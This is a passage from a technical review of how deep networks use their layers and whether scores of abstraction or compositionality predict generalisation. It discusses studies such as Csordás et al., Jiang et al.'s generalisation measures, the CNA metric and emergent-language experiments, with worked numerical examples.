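However, deep networks do not always show this behaviour on hierarchical tasks. Cagnetta and colleagues also made grammars in which every string is equally common in every class, so the counts carry no information about the class. Deep networks did little better than guessing on these grammars, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Natural images and text may be learnable partly because their individual parts correlate with the answer.

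### Whether harder problems use more layers

In a transformer, the residual stream carries early information past every layer, so a late layer doesn't have to build on the one before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether language models use their layers to combine intermediate results. If a model solves a problem step by step before producing a token, each step has to come in a later layer than the results it uses, so problems with more steps should need more layers.

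Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the updates from later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed the later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, although layers in both halves mattered for the output. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no effect. They concluded that these layers mainly refine the prediction of the next token and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

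To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score. Like Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, it is a weighted average of layer numbers, but each layer's weight is its effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples for each level of difficulty, they found that the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise finds that effective depth does not increase with difficulty or after training on long written reasoning.

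Another test replaced a single token's vector with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to find the layer up to which the model still needed that token. A model that calculates (2 + 3) × 4 step by step should need the 4 until a later layer than the 2 and the 3. In the Llama models, however, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle layer and not after it.

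They also trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But this result comes from one pair of models, and the error measure gives most weight to the largest activations, so it could miss a new computation that affects only small ones.

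The pattern had exceptions. Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all its layers, and small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps.

### Tracing intermediate results

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with a task that has one-word answers. Each story contains a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must answer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Like Joshi and colleagues, they applied the model's final output weights to every layer, a method known as the logit lens. In four of the larger models, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

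They also traced how information moved between tokens. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then restored the original vector at one token in one layer. Suppose the original story gives "brother" a score 4 points above "uncle", and the changed story puts it 2 points below. If restoring one vector puts "brother" 1 point ahead, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 50 per cent. Restoring the changed word's vector helps recover the original answer only while the rest of the model still depends on that vector, and restoring the last token's vector helps only once the information has reached that token.

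On longer chains, the models generally started to move information between tokens at earlier layers, and so used more layers to combine it. The main version of this test used stories that contained only brothers and sisters before the change, so a model could answer by noticing the one unusual relation, without working through the chain. More varied stories gave similar trends, but Curth and colleagues included stories whether or not the model answered them correctly. The test therefore shows that the models process longer chains differently, but not that they compose the relations correctly.

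Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also found that easier predictions appear in earlier layers, with function words and punctuation becoming readable before nouns and verbs. Nouns may appear later only because they are harder to predict, so this result does not show that the model builds them from intermediate results. A causal experiment gives better evidence of stages. They took a vector from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while Pythia-6.9B answered a question with options A to D. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still chose a letter, but when they inserted it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers therefore seem to choose among options that earlier layers have already made available.

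The most direct evidence that later layers build on earlier ones comes from questions with an intermediate answer. To name the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, a model could first identify France, which researchers call the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a pathway in which early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that intermediate representations acting as bridge entities have a causal effect on the final answer. Such causal evidence is needed to show that the model uses the intermediate answer, and it is especially strong when replacing the representation of France with one of Italy changes the final answer from Paris to Rome.

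Such a pathway is compatible with a constant depth score. A model could build on intermediate results by identifying every bridge entity around layer 10 and every final answer around layer 25, however hard the question is. The depth score is therefore not enough to support Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that models do not break problems into subproblems. Their test of how long each token matters is more relevant, but they examined only individual examples.

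The depth score also leaves out some of the computation that Curth and colleagues measured, because it counts a layer's effect on later tokens but not on the current one. Layers near the output can also be essential without supplying intermediate results to other layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that removing middle and deep layers damages reasoning, while measures of likelihood and retrieval depend mostly on shallow layers. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers matter for the output.

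The studies conflict more directly over fine-tuning. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the apparent increase in depth mostly involved the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues found clearer changes in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on family stories, especially when the training did not preserve general language ability. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. A better comparison would replace the intermediate results in chains of different lengths and record the last layer at which each replacement still changes the answer as predicted. If a model composes the relations one at a time, that layer should come later for each successive step.

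## Testing whether a score predicts accuracy on ordinary test data

A layer can support accurate answers on ordinary test data without being abstract. Suppose training doubles all of Layer A's averages, to (2s, 2c, 2sc), and leaves the noise unchanged. The error rate of a probe along the shape axis then falls from 16 per cent to 2.3 per cent, the rate in Layer B. But the abstraction score for shape is still 0, compared with 0.6 in Layer B. Ordinary test data contain no new combinations, so a concept does not need the same direction in every context. Researchers need many networks to test whether those with higher scores are more accurate in practice, because each network supplies only one score and one accuracy.

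### Comparing networks fairly

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, designed a careful test of this kind. They varied seven training choices, or hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, the optimiser and the penalty on large weights. Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network they computed a range of complexity measures, numbers that should be larger when the generalisation gap is larger. A measure could use the training data but not the test data.

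Training stopped for each network when its loss reached about 0.01. If some networks had trained for longer than others, the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap.

The rank correlation they used, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

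It is 1 if the network with the higher score always has the larger gap, and 0 if the score is no help. One can use it for accuracy in the same way. But a high τ can be misleading when the networks come from different datasets, as in this invented example with four networks trained on digits and four on photographs:

| Digits: score | Digits: accuracy | Photographs: score | Photographs: accuracy |
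|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.4 | 70% |

Within each dataset, the correlation between score and accuracy is exactly 0. Over all eight networks, the ordinary correlation is 0.96 and τ is 16/28, or 0.57, because score and accuracy rank the networks in the same order in all 16 pairs that mix the two datasets. Both values reflect only the difference between the datasets, since digits are easier to classify than photographs.

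A score can also do well within one dataset merely by reflecting the architecture. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 in their experiments. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The depth measure's average is 0.11.

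Another check is whether the score adds anything to what the researcher already knows about the networks. For a pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher score and V_g which has the larger gap. If U stands for the known hyperparameters, the share of the remaining uncertainty about V_g that the score removes is

I(V_μ; V_g | U) / H(V_g | U).

Jiang and colleagues calculated this share for every choice of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the smallest value. If the two networks in a pair are equally likely to have the larger gap, a score that orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly gets 0.28. A score that orders 80 per cent of them wrongly also gets 0.28, so this check has to accompany a rank correlation. If the networks differ in dataset and training loss, U should include those too.

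### The Cognitive Neural Activation metric

Gain and Siegelmann claim that their measure of abstraction, the Cognitive Neural Activation metric (CNA), predicts accuracy. The metric comes from an analysis of two decades of brain scans, in which regions far from the sensory areas were relatively more active during tasks that people rated as more abstract.

To compute the CNA, one sorts the pixel values of each image x into 1,000 bins between 0 and 1. If p_b is the share of values in bin b, the entropy is

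α(x) = −Σ p_b log p_b.

For each layer ℓ, the total φ_ℓ(x) is the sum of all its units' weighted sums, before the non-linear function. β(x) is the slope of the best straight line through these totals when they are plotted against ℓ. It is positive when activity is concentrated in the deeper layers. The CNA is the ordinary correlation between α(x) and β(x) across the images, and it doesn't use their labels.

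For example, a network with three layers might give these totals for three digits:

| Image | Entropy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 8 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 6 |

The slope rises with the entropy, and the CNA is 0.97.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Neural Networks Abstract Like Humans* (2019), describes 147 network instances from six image datasets and four architectures. The published version describes close to 200. Gain and Siegelmann say the CNA is highly correlated with test accuracy, but the earlier version gives only a plot, with no correlation coefficient. For this plot they sorted the instances by test accuracy and averaged them in groups of 25, which removes most of the scatter. A correlation of only 0.3 across single instances would rise above 0.8 across such averages.

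The 147 instances also include repeated measurements of the same networks, because Gain and Siegelmann measured each network after every 20 passes through the training data. They paired six datasets with four architectures and left out one of the 24 pairs because it failed to converge, so the remaining 23 supply more than six instances each on average. Instances from the same training run share their architecture, their images and much of what the network has learned. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.61 if it came from 147 independent networks, and 0.11 to 0.76 if it came from 23.

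Counting snapshots from different stages of training as separate data points also creates a correlation, because test accuracy and the CNA both rise during training. The CNA rises fastest at the start. Gain and Siegelmann explain why it rises. In a small network trained on digits, the weight changes that raise an image's slope point in almost the same direction as those that raise the network's output, so reducing the training loss tends to raise the CNA as well. But even the number of training passes would correlate with accuracy across such snapshots. Like the invented example, the collection also mixes easy datasets, such as handwritten digits, with hard ones, such as ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A convincing test would compare finished networks with the same training loss within each dataset.

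Pixel entropy is also a doubtful measure of abstraction, since random static scores very high and scrambling a photograph's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. In Gain and Siegelmann's conference slides, α stands for the difficulty of the input, which is easier to defend. But an image can be difficult because it is blurred or cluttered, even if it shows nothing abstract.

The slope also has a problem, because it depends on the scale of each layer. In a network with ReLU, multiplying the first layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. In the example, the first layer's totals become 100, 120 and 140, the slopes become −46, −50 and −57, and the CNA falls from 0.97 to −0.99. Ordinary training would not rescale a layer in this way, so the CNA may still predict accuracy among networks trained alike. But a high CNA cannot itself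 make a network accurate. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about simple linear classifiers. A valid limit on the error can include the length of the weight vector, although changing that length after training does not change the classifier's decisions.

### Predicting the gap with the CNA-Margin

A high CNA is of little help in predicting the generalisation gap, so Gain and Siegelmann defined a separate measure, CNA-Margin. They plot slope against entropy once for the training images and once for the test images, and find the area of the largest polygon that fits between the two curves. They then multiply this area by the network's margin. The margin for an image is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, and they use the largest value over a sample of training images.

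The CNA-Margin correlated with the gap more strongly than several measures based on weight size. Its advantage was clearest when Gain and Siegelmann added 30 networks trained on random noise with random labels, and when they added 75 networks trained with 10 to 50 per cent of their labels shuffled.

These comparisons favour the CNA-Margin in two ways. First, it uses the test images, though not their labels. The rival measures did not need those images, and the rules of Jiang and colleagues forbid using them. The code that Gain and Siegelmann released, *CNA*, requires both the training and test images. Second, some of the datasets have random labels, which create large gaps between training and test accuracy. With ten random classes, a network that memorises its training set has a gap of about 90 points, so a measure can correlate better with the gap just by separating these datasets from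 the rest. Jiang and colleagues warn that varying the share of random labels can mislead.

### Large comparisons of measures

In Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, several measures from learning theory failed to predict the gap. Networks with more weights had a slight tendency towards smaller gaps (τ = −0.18), even though a larger network can fit more patterns by chance. A measure based on how much each layer can stretch its input tended to fall as the gap grew (τ = −0.54), when it should have risen.

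The best sharpness-based measure did much better. It reflects how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10 per cent. Its τ was 0.48, or 0.52 when averaged over comparisons that varied one hyperparameter at a time. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points scored 0.71 and 0.49.

The usefulness of the stretching measure depended on what the researcher already knew. If the researcher knew one hyperparameter other than depth, the measure removed 20 to 28 per cent of the uncertainty about which network had the larger gap. It removed only 8 per cent if the researcher knew the depth, so most of its information was about depth.

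Dziugaite and colleagues object that an average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The experiments varied width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data, and they judged each measure by its worst result across these changes. No measure beat a coin flip by this standard, because for at least one type of change, each measure always predicted the wrong direction.

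Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and those based on the size of the weights did best for changes in learning rate. All of them predicted the effects of width and depth poorly. This matters for measures of layers, because a score that changes with depth for reasons unrelated to accuracy cannot be used to show that deeper networks generalise better by being more abstract.

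### The 2020 competition

These comparisons mostly tested measures computed from weights and outputs. A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also tested measures of hidden representations. The organisers, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), describe it in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. The program had no access to test data, and most of the networks were hidden from the entrants. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy. The final ranking used the conditional information share described above, averaged over four collections of networks that the entrants had never seen.

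Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplies two measures. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which shows how compact the classes are in a layer. If S_i is the typical distance of class i's representations from their average, and M_ij is the distance between the averages of classes i and j, the index for two classes is

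(S₁ + S₂) / M₁₂.

With more classes, the index is the average of each class's largest such ratio. In Layer A, colour, the interaction and the noise give the squares and the circles a scatter of √5 each. Their averages are 2 apart, so the index is 2.24. In Layer B the averages are 4 apart, which lowers the index to 1.12. Labels based on the interaction sc would also give 2.24 in Layer A, so the index measures separation rather than consistent encoding.

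The other measure, label-wise mixup, blends two training images of the same class in equal parts and counts how often the network misclassifies the result. Natekar and Sharma also submitted an alternative that applies the same blending and then estimates how far the blended images lie from the boundary between classes. The scores, as percentages of the maximum, were:

| Images (and training) | Davies–Bouldin index × mixup | Margin after mixup |
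|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (public) | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| SVHN (public) | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation (development) | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| CINIC-10, without it (development) | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| Flowers (final) | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| Pets (final) | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| Fashion items (final) | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered training images (final) | 25.9 | 20.8 |

A score of 44 corresponds to ordering roughly 87 per cent of pairs correctly, and a score of 9 to about 68 per cent. The winning measure therefore contained information about networks not used to develop it, but the amount varied greatly between collections. The margin measure beat it on five of the eight collections. The winner's higher average on the final four, 22.9 against 13.9, came mostly from the flowers collection. Without that collection, the averages would have been 15.9 and 14.7.

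It is also unclear how much the result has to do with abstraction. Natekar and Sharma expected the middle and deeper layers to be the best places to measure compactness, and on the public collections they were. On CIFAR-10, the index alone scored 25.2 at the third-to-last layer but 1.8 at the first. Yet the general version of the index uses the first layer, which Natekar and Sharma found most suitable for comparing different architectures. The first layer responds mainly to edges and colours, so compact classes there are not evidence of abstract concepts built up over many layers.

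Mixup depends even less on hidden representations. It tests the network's outputs on new images that resemble the training images, much as an ordinary test set does. Natekar and Sharma also tried blending representations inside the network, but found that blending images was more predictive overall. On SVHN, mixup on images scored 22.8, against 12.1 for blending at the first convolutional layer.

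### Evidence since the competition

Other work has used margins at the hidden layers, which measure how far a representation has to move before the network changes its answer. *A Margin-Based Measure of Generalization for Deep Networks*, which predates the competition, reports that predicting the gap requires margins from several layers. *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel) argues that input margins are also predictive. If so, success with hidden margins does not show that the hidden representations play a special role. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) compares measures that apply to single layers and releases a collection of trained networks for further tests.

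*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, and includes tests with three architectures on two image datasets. The large comparisons did not include the abstraction score, additive R² or tree reconstruction error, so they do not show whether those scores predict accuracy on ordinary test data. Most of the image collections they used lack the crossed concepts that such scores need.

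In comparisons of language models by Joshi and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, neither the last layer's intrinsic dimension nor probe accuracy for syntax reliably predicted performance.

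## Whether compositional representations predict success on new combinations

A layer's compositional structure should matter more for new combinations than for ordinary test data. A layer that adds a "blue" vector to a "square" vector could represent blue squares correctly even if none appeared in training. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different components to read the representation. The component may be a second network, a decoder that generates images, or a simple linear classifier.

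### Languages that networks invent

Early tests used communication games. One network, the speaker, receives an object as input and sends a string of symbols to another network, the listener, which uses this message to identify the object. The networks start without a language and develop one during training. Researchers treat the message as the representation and can score its compositionality much as they would score a hidden layer's.

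In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from different random starting weights. The speaker saw two objects with two attributes each, and the listener earned partial credit for partly correct answers. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. TRE, the error left when the messages are rebuilt from parts, correlated with the gap between training and test reward (r = 0.50), so reward tended to drop less on new object pairs when the language was more compositional. But TRE also correlated with reward itself (r = 0.57), so the more compositional languages tended to earn less.

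Much of this came from trivial languages. If the speaker always sends the same message, TRE is 0 and there is hardly any gap, because the listener does badly on both familiar and new objects. However, both correlations remained when Andreas kept only the pairs that earned more than 0.5 on new objects (0.60 with the gap and 0.38 with reward). Languages with very different TREs could also do almost equally well. For example, two languages with TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 had test rewards of 0.61 and 0.59.

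Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) ran many more games in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. Each input had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the listener had to name the value of every attribute. They withheld a random 10 per cent of the combinations from training and analysed only runs with more than 99.9 per cent training accuracy, which excludes trivial languages.

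Besides topographic similarity, they used a measure called positional disentanglement. For each position j in the message, let a₁ be the attribute about which the symbol s_j gives the most information and a₂ the runner-up. The score is the average over positions of

[I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. A language whose first letter names the colour and whose second letter names the shape scores 1. A third measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, ignores order and uses the number of times each symbol occurs.

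Accuracy on new combinations depended strongly on the number of possible inputs (rank correlation 0.86) and was almost perfect when that number was large. The compositionality measures predicted very little. Chaabouni and colleagues correlated each measure with accuracy in 141 settings and found a correlation significant at the 1 per cent level in only four. In one setting, languages with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

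Most settings had at most ten runs, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.8 to count as significant. The large number of tests partly makes up for this. If the true correlation had been 0.5 everywhere, about one test in eight would have been significant, or roughly 50 of the 423, but only seven were. The tests could still have missed a weak relation, especially where nearly every run had almost perfect accuracy.

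Chaabouni and colleagues also found that 90 per cent of the languages with a positional score above 0.5 were more than 80 per cent accurate on new combinations. Among languages scoring above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, the share was 50 per cent, and for topographic similarity it was 11 per cent. They conclude that positional compositionality is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation. However, these shares combine all the settings, and accuracy depends heavily on the size of the input space. The 90 per cent figure supports their conclusion only if it exceeds the share among less compositional languages in the same settings. Compositional languages had a clearer advantage in how easily new networks learned them.

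### Matching the representation to the task

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, offer a reason for the missing correlation. They replaced the speaker with a fixed language and varied what the listener had to output. Each input was a pair of numbers, p and q, with 31 possible values each. The compositional language sent p and q. The entangled language sent p − q and p + q, with both results wrapping round after 31 values, like the hours on a clock. They trained listeners 20 times in each condition and tested them on a random fifth of the pairs. For one type of listener, a recurrent network called an LSTM, average accuracy on the new pairs was:

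| What the listener has to output | Compositional language | Entangled language |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 97% | 8% |
| p − q and p + q | 6% | 97% |
| Other mixtures of p and q | 0% | 0% |

The listener generalised when each symbol in the message gave one of the required outputs. It almost always failed when it had to combine the two symbols, whichever language it received. Since p − q and p + q determine p and q here, the differences and sums could equally well be the basic attributes, and the language labelled compositional would then be labelled non-compositional, and vice versa. A compositionality score therefore depends on the researcher's list of concepts, and it can predict generalisation only if the task uses the same list.

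In their second experiment, the message gave the position of a point in a disc. One language used horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the other used axes rotated by 45 degrees. The listeners learned both at almost the same speed and did about equally well on new points, because a linear output layer can learn rotated coordinates as easily as the original ones. Positional disentanglement would penalise the rotated code, but additive R² would not, because the code is still a sum of one vector per coordinate, apart from rounding. Additive R² is therefore the more suitable measure for a layer read by linear weights.

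### When the decoder fails

Other researchers tested disentangled representations, in which separate activations encode separate factors such as shape and position. They often used variational autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, found that success depended on which combinations they withheld from training. In the easiest condition, they excluded one combination of all the factors, such as large blue squares on the left. In a harder one, they excluded a combination of only some of the factors, such as blue squares of any size in any position. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, reports that networks with highly disentangled latents succeeded in the easiest condition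 and failed in the harder one. The easiest condition requires much less generalisation because the network has already seen blue squares of other sizes and in other positions. The follow-up suggests that earlier studies reporting success may have tested only such easy cases.

Montero and colleagues also skipped the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled latents, but it still failed on new combinations. Those latents recorded every factor exactly, even for the new combinations, so the failure had to come from the decoder. In networks that learn their own latents, the encoder may also map new combinations to the wrong latents, and *Lost in Latent Space* tries to separate these two explanations.

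Montero and colleagues studied only some kinds of network, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites later work in which compositional representations were not enough for generalisation to new combinations, because networks memorised combinations or used shortcuts. It still describes the relation between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as an open question.

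### New classes and new sentences

Tests with simpler readers gave more positive results. In zero-shot learning, a network has to recognise classes absent from training, using a list of attributes for each class. A new bird species, for example, may be a new combination of familiar wing colours and beak shapes.

In *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) trained image encoders with several methods, including label prediction and image reconstruction. They avoided pretrained networks, whose training images might have included the supposedly new classes. They then froze each encoder and trained a small network to match its representations with the attribute lists. To measure compositionality, they divided the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, so a lower ratio means the real attributes explain the representations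 better.

The ratio's correlation with accuracy on new classes was −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. Sylvain and colleagues attribute the weak correlation for scenes to the attribute lists. The lists averaged annotators' descriptions of single images over each class, so a listed attribute might not be visible in a given image.

A low ratio can mean that the attributes combine additively or that they account for a larger share of the variance. An encoder that mainly records the background will have a ratio close to 1 and poor accuracy, even if the small part of its representation that concerns the bird is perfectly additive. Encoders trained to reconstruct images responded more to similarity between pixels than to similarity between attributes, and they did worse on new classes. The correlation may therefore only show that an encoder has to capture the attributes to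 do well on new classes.

*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure for language that does not need a list of parts or a composition rule. If a network builds the meaning of "red apples" before combining it with other words, its representation of that phrase should not depend on the rest of the sentence. The measure computes the phrase's vector twice, once in the full sentence and once with attention to the surrounding words blocked, and takes the cosine distance between the two. A search then finds the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance. The tree score is the average total distance for random trees minus the total for the best tree.

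The sentence "red apples rot" has two possible trees, one containing the phrase "red apples" and the other "apples rot". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples rot", and everything else is the same in both trees. The score is the average of the two distances minus the lower one, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A network that ignores context scores 0, because all its distances are 0. Murty and colleagues prove that the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the network is at most the total distance for the best tree.

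They trained small transformers on three datasets whose test sets contain new combinations. One dataset, GeoQuery, consists of questions about US geography, and the other two use artificial grammars. The tree score rose during training in seven of eight encoders. On two of the three datasets, it correlated better with accuracy on new combinations than accuracy on familiar combinations did. This comparison is fairly weak because accuracy on familiar combinations often approaches 100 per cent. It then no longer distinguishes between networks, so almost any score that still varies might do better.

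### What linear readouts require

Uselis and colleagues avoid the problem of a complicated decoder by considering only linear readouts, with one linear classifier for each concept. They assume that these readouts generalise to new combinations and derive what the layer must look like. Their definition of successful generalisation has three conditions:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, there is some vector that the readouts would classify as that combination.
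- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers k concepts with two values each. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations or all of the smaller planned sets described earlier, which have k + 1 combinations each. If readouts trained by gradient descent meet the three conditions, the layer's vectors must be exact sums of one vector per concept value, and the directions of different concepts must be at right angles.

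The proof uses a known property of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate the training points, long training turns it towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points. Stability implies that every training point is one of these nearest points. The shape readout therefore gives the same output for all squares and the opposite output for all circles, whatever their colour. Uselis and colleagues show from this that changing the shape always adds the same vector, and that the shape readout points along this vector. Since the readout does not respond to colour, the colour direction must be at right angles to the readout direction.

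With two concepts, a permitted set contains three of the four combinations. The following table shows the outputs of maximum-margin readouts for the blue square after training on the other three. As before, s is the shape and c is the colour. The outputs are scaled so that the training points nearest the decision boundary have outputs of +1 and −1.

| Average representation | Shape readout (square = +1) | Colour readout (blue = −1) |
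|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | +1 | −1 |
| (s + c, c) | −1 | 0 |
| (2s, 2c, sc) | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Layer B: (2s, c, sc) | +0.56 | +0.78 |
| Layer A: (s, c, sc) | −0.33 | +0.33 |

Only the first layer has the required structure, and only its outputs are exactly right. The second layer is also a perfect sum, so its additive R² and both abstraction scores are 1. But its shape and colour directions are 45 degrees apart, and its readouts classify the blue square as a circle and do not determine its colour. Layer A fails on both concepts, while Layer B fails only on colour, the weaker of the two.

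The layer (2s, 2c, sc) has an interaction component but still gives the right label for both concepts, whichever combination is missing. Correct answers on new combinations therefore don't require an exact sum. The layer breaks only the stability condition, because the outputs for the blue square would be +1 and −1 if it had been in the training set. The theorem rules out small interactions because it also requires the probabilities to stay the same.

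Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that in the same setting an exact sum with directions at right angles is sufficient for the readouts to generalise. They show that reading k concepts linearly takes at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

The theorem assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readouts change with the training set, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once, on one collection of data. The sufficiency result also assumes that the encoder puts every new combination in the right place. This assumption could fail if networks develop compositional representations only for combinations in their training data, as McCoy and colleagues suggest they may. Uselis and colleagues list the fixed encoder and the requirement of exact stability as limitations. In their experiments with networks trained from scratch on synthetic data, additive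 and orthogonal structure did emerge, especially with more concepts.

### Additive structure and accuracy in vision models

Uselis and colleagues measured additive R² in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families to see how close existing encoders come to this structure. They trained a linear probe for each concept and kept only the part of each representation that lies in the directions the probes use, which removes information about anything other than the chosen concepts. They then whitened the result before fitting the sums.

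This projected, whitened R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 for the random-network baseline, depending on the dataset. The trained encoders scored higher than the baseline on every dataset, but much of the variance remained unexplained even within the probes' directions.

When probes were trained on 10 per cent of the combinations, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on combinations the probes had not seen, though the encoders may have seen them. This held on all three datasets, and the random network had a low R² and low accuracy. The main text shows this in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficient.

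The two quantities are not independent, because the probes that produce the accuracy also select the directions in which R² is measured. Suppose a layer has two activations, s and c, each with random noise added. There is no interaction, so the layer is equally easy to read for familiar and new combinations. With a noise standard deviation of 1, R² is 0.5 and a probe is 84 per cent accurate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is 0.8 and accuracy is 98 per cent. Reducing the noise raises both R² and accuracy because it makes the concepts easier to read, but it does not make the layer more compositional.

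This explanation is less convincing for a dataset such as dSprites, where the listed concepts determine the whole image. Any scatter in the representations that a sum of the concepts' separate contributions doesn't explain must then come from interactions between the concepts. But such scatter also makes familiar combinations harder to decode, so the correlation still doesn't show a connection specific to new combinations.

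Uselis and colleagues report that the correlation held when the training set contained anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the combinations. At 99.9 per cent, almost every test combination has many close neighbours in the training set, as in Montero and colleagues' easiest condition. The correlation there probably reflects, at least in part, how readable the concepts are in general.

The relation also appeared when the probes were text vectors that CLIP-style encoders produced from phrases such as "a photo of a cat". These probes were not fitted to the test images, so overfitting to a small set of combinations cannot explain the result. But the same text vectors again determined both R² and accuracy. A more independent test would choose the directions with probes from one part of the grid and measure accuracy with probes trained on another part. It would also test whether R² still predicts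 accuracy on new combinations among encoders that are equally accurate on familiar ones.

### Homomorphism error in small transformers

In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to test whether changing the representations improves generalisation. The transformers translate commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes "jump jump". The commands consist of basic actions, modifiers such as "twice", and the connector "then".

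Homomorphism error is similar to TRE but uses the network's own vectors for the parts. An operator learns to predict the vector for "jump twice" from the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the error is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. An and Du average the results for three types of operator: linear, bilinear (which multiplies coordinates of the two vectors) and a small neural network.

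In one experiment, the training commands had up to 15 meaningless words inserted, and the test commands had none. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, the error for modifiers grew from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. Quadratic and cubic curves predicting average accuracy from the error each had an R² of 0.73.

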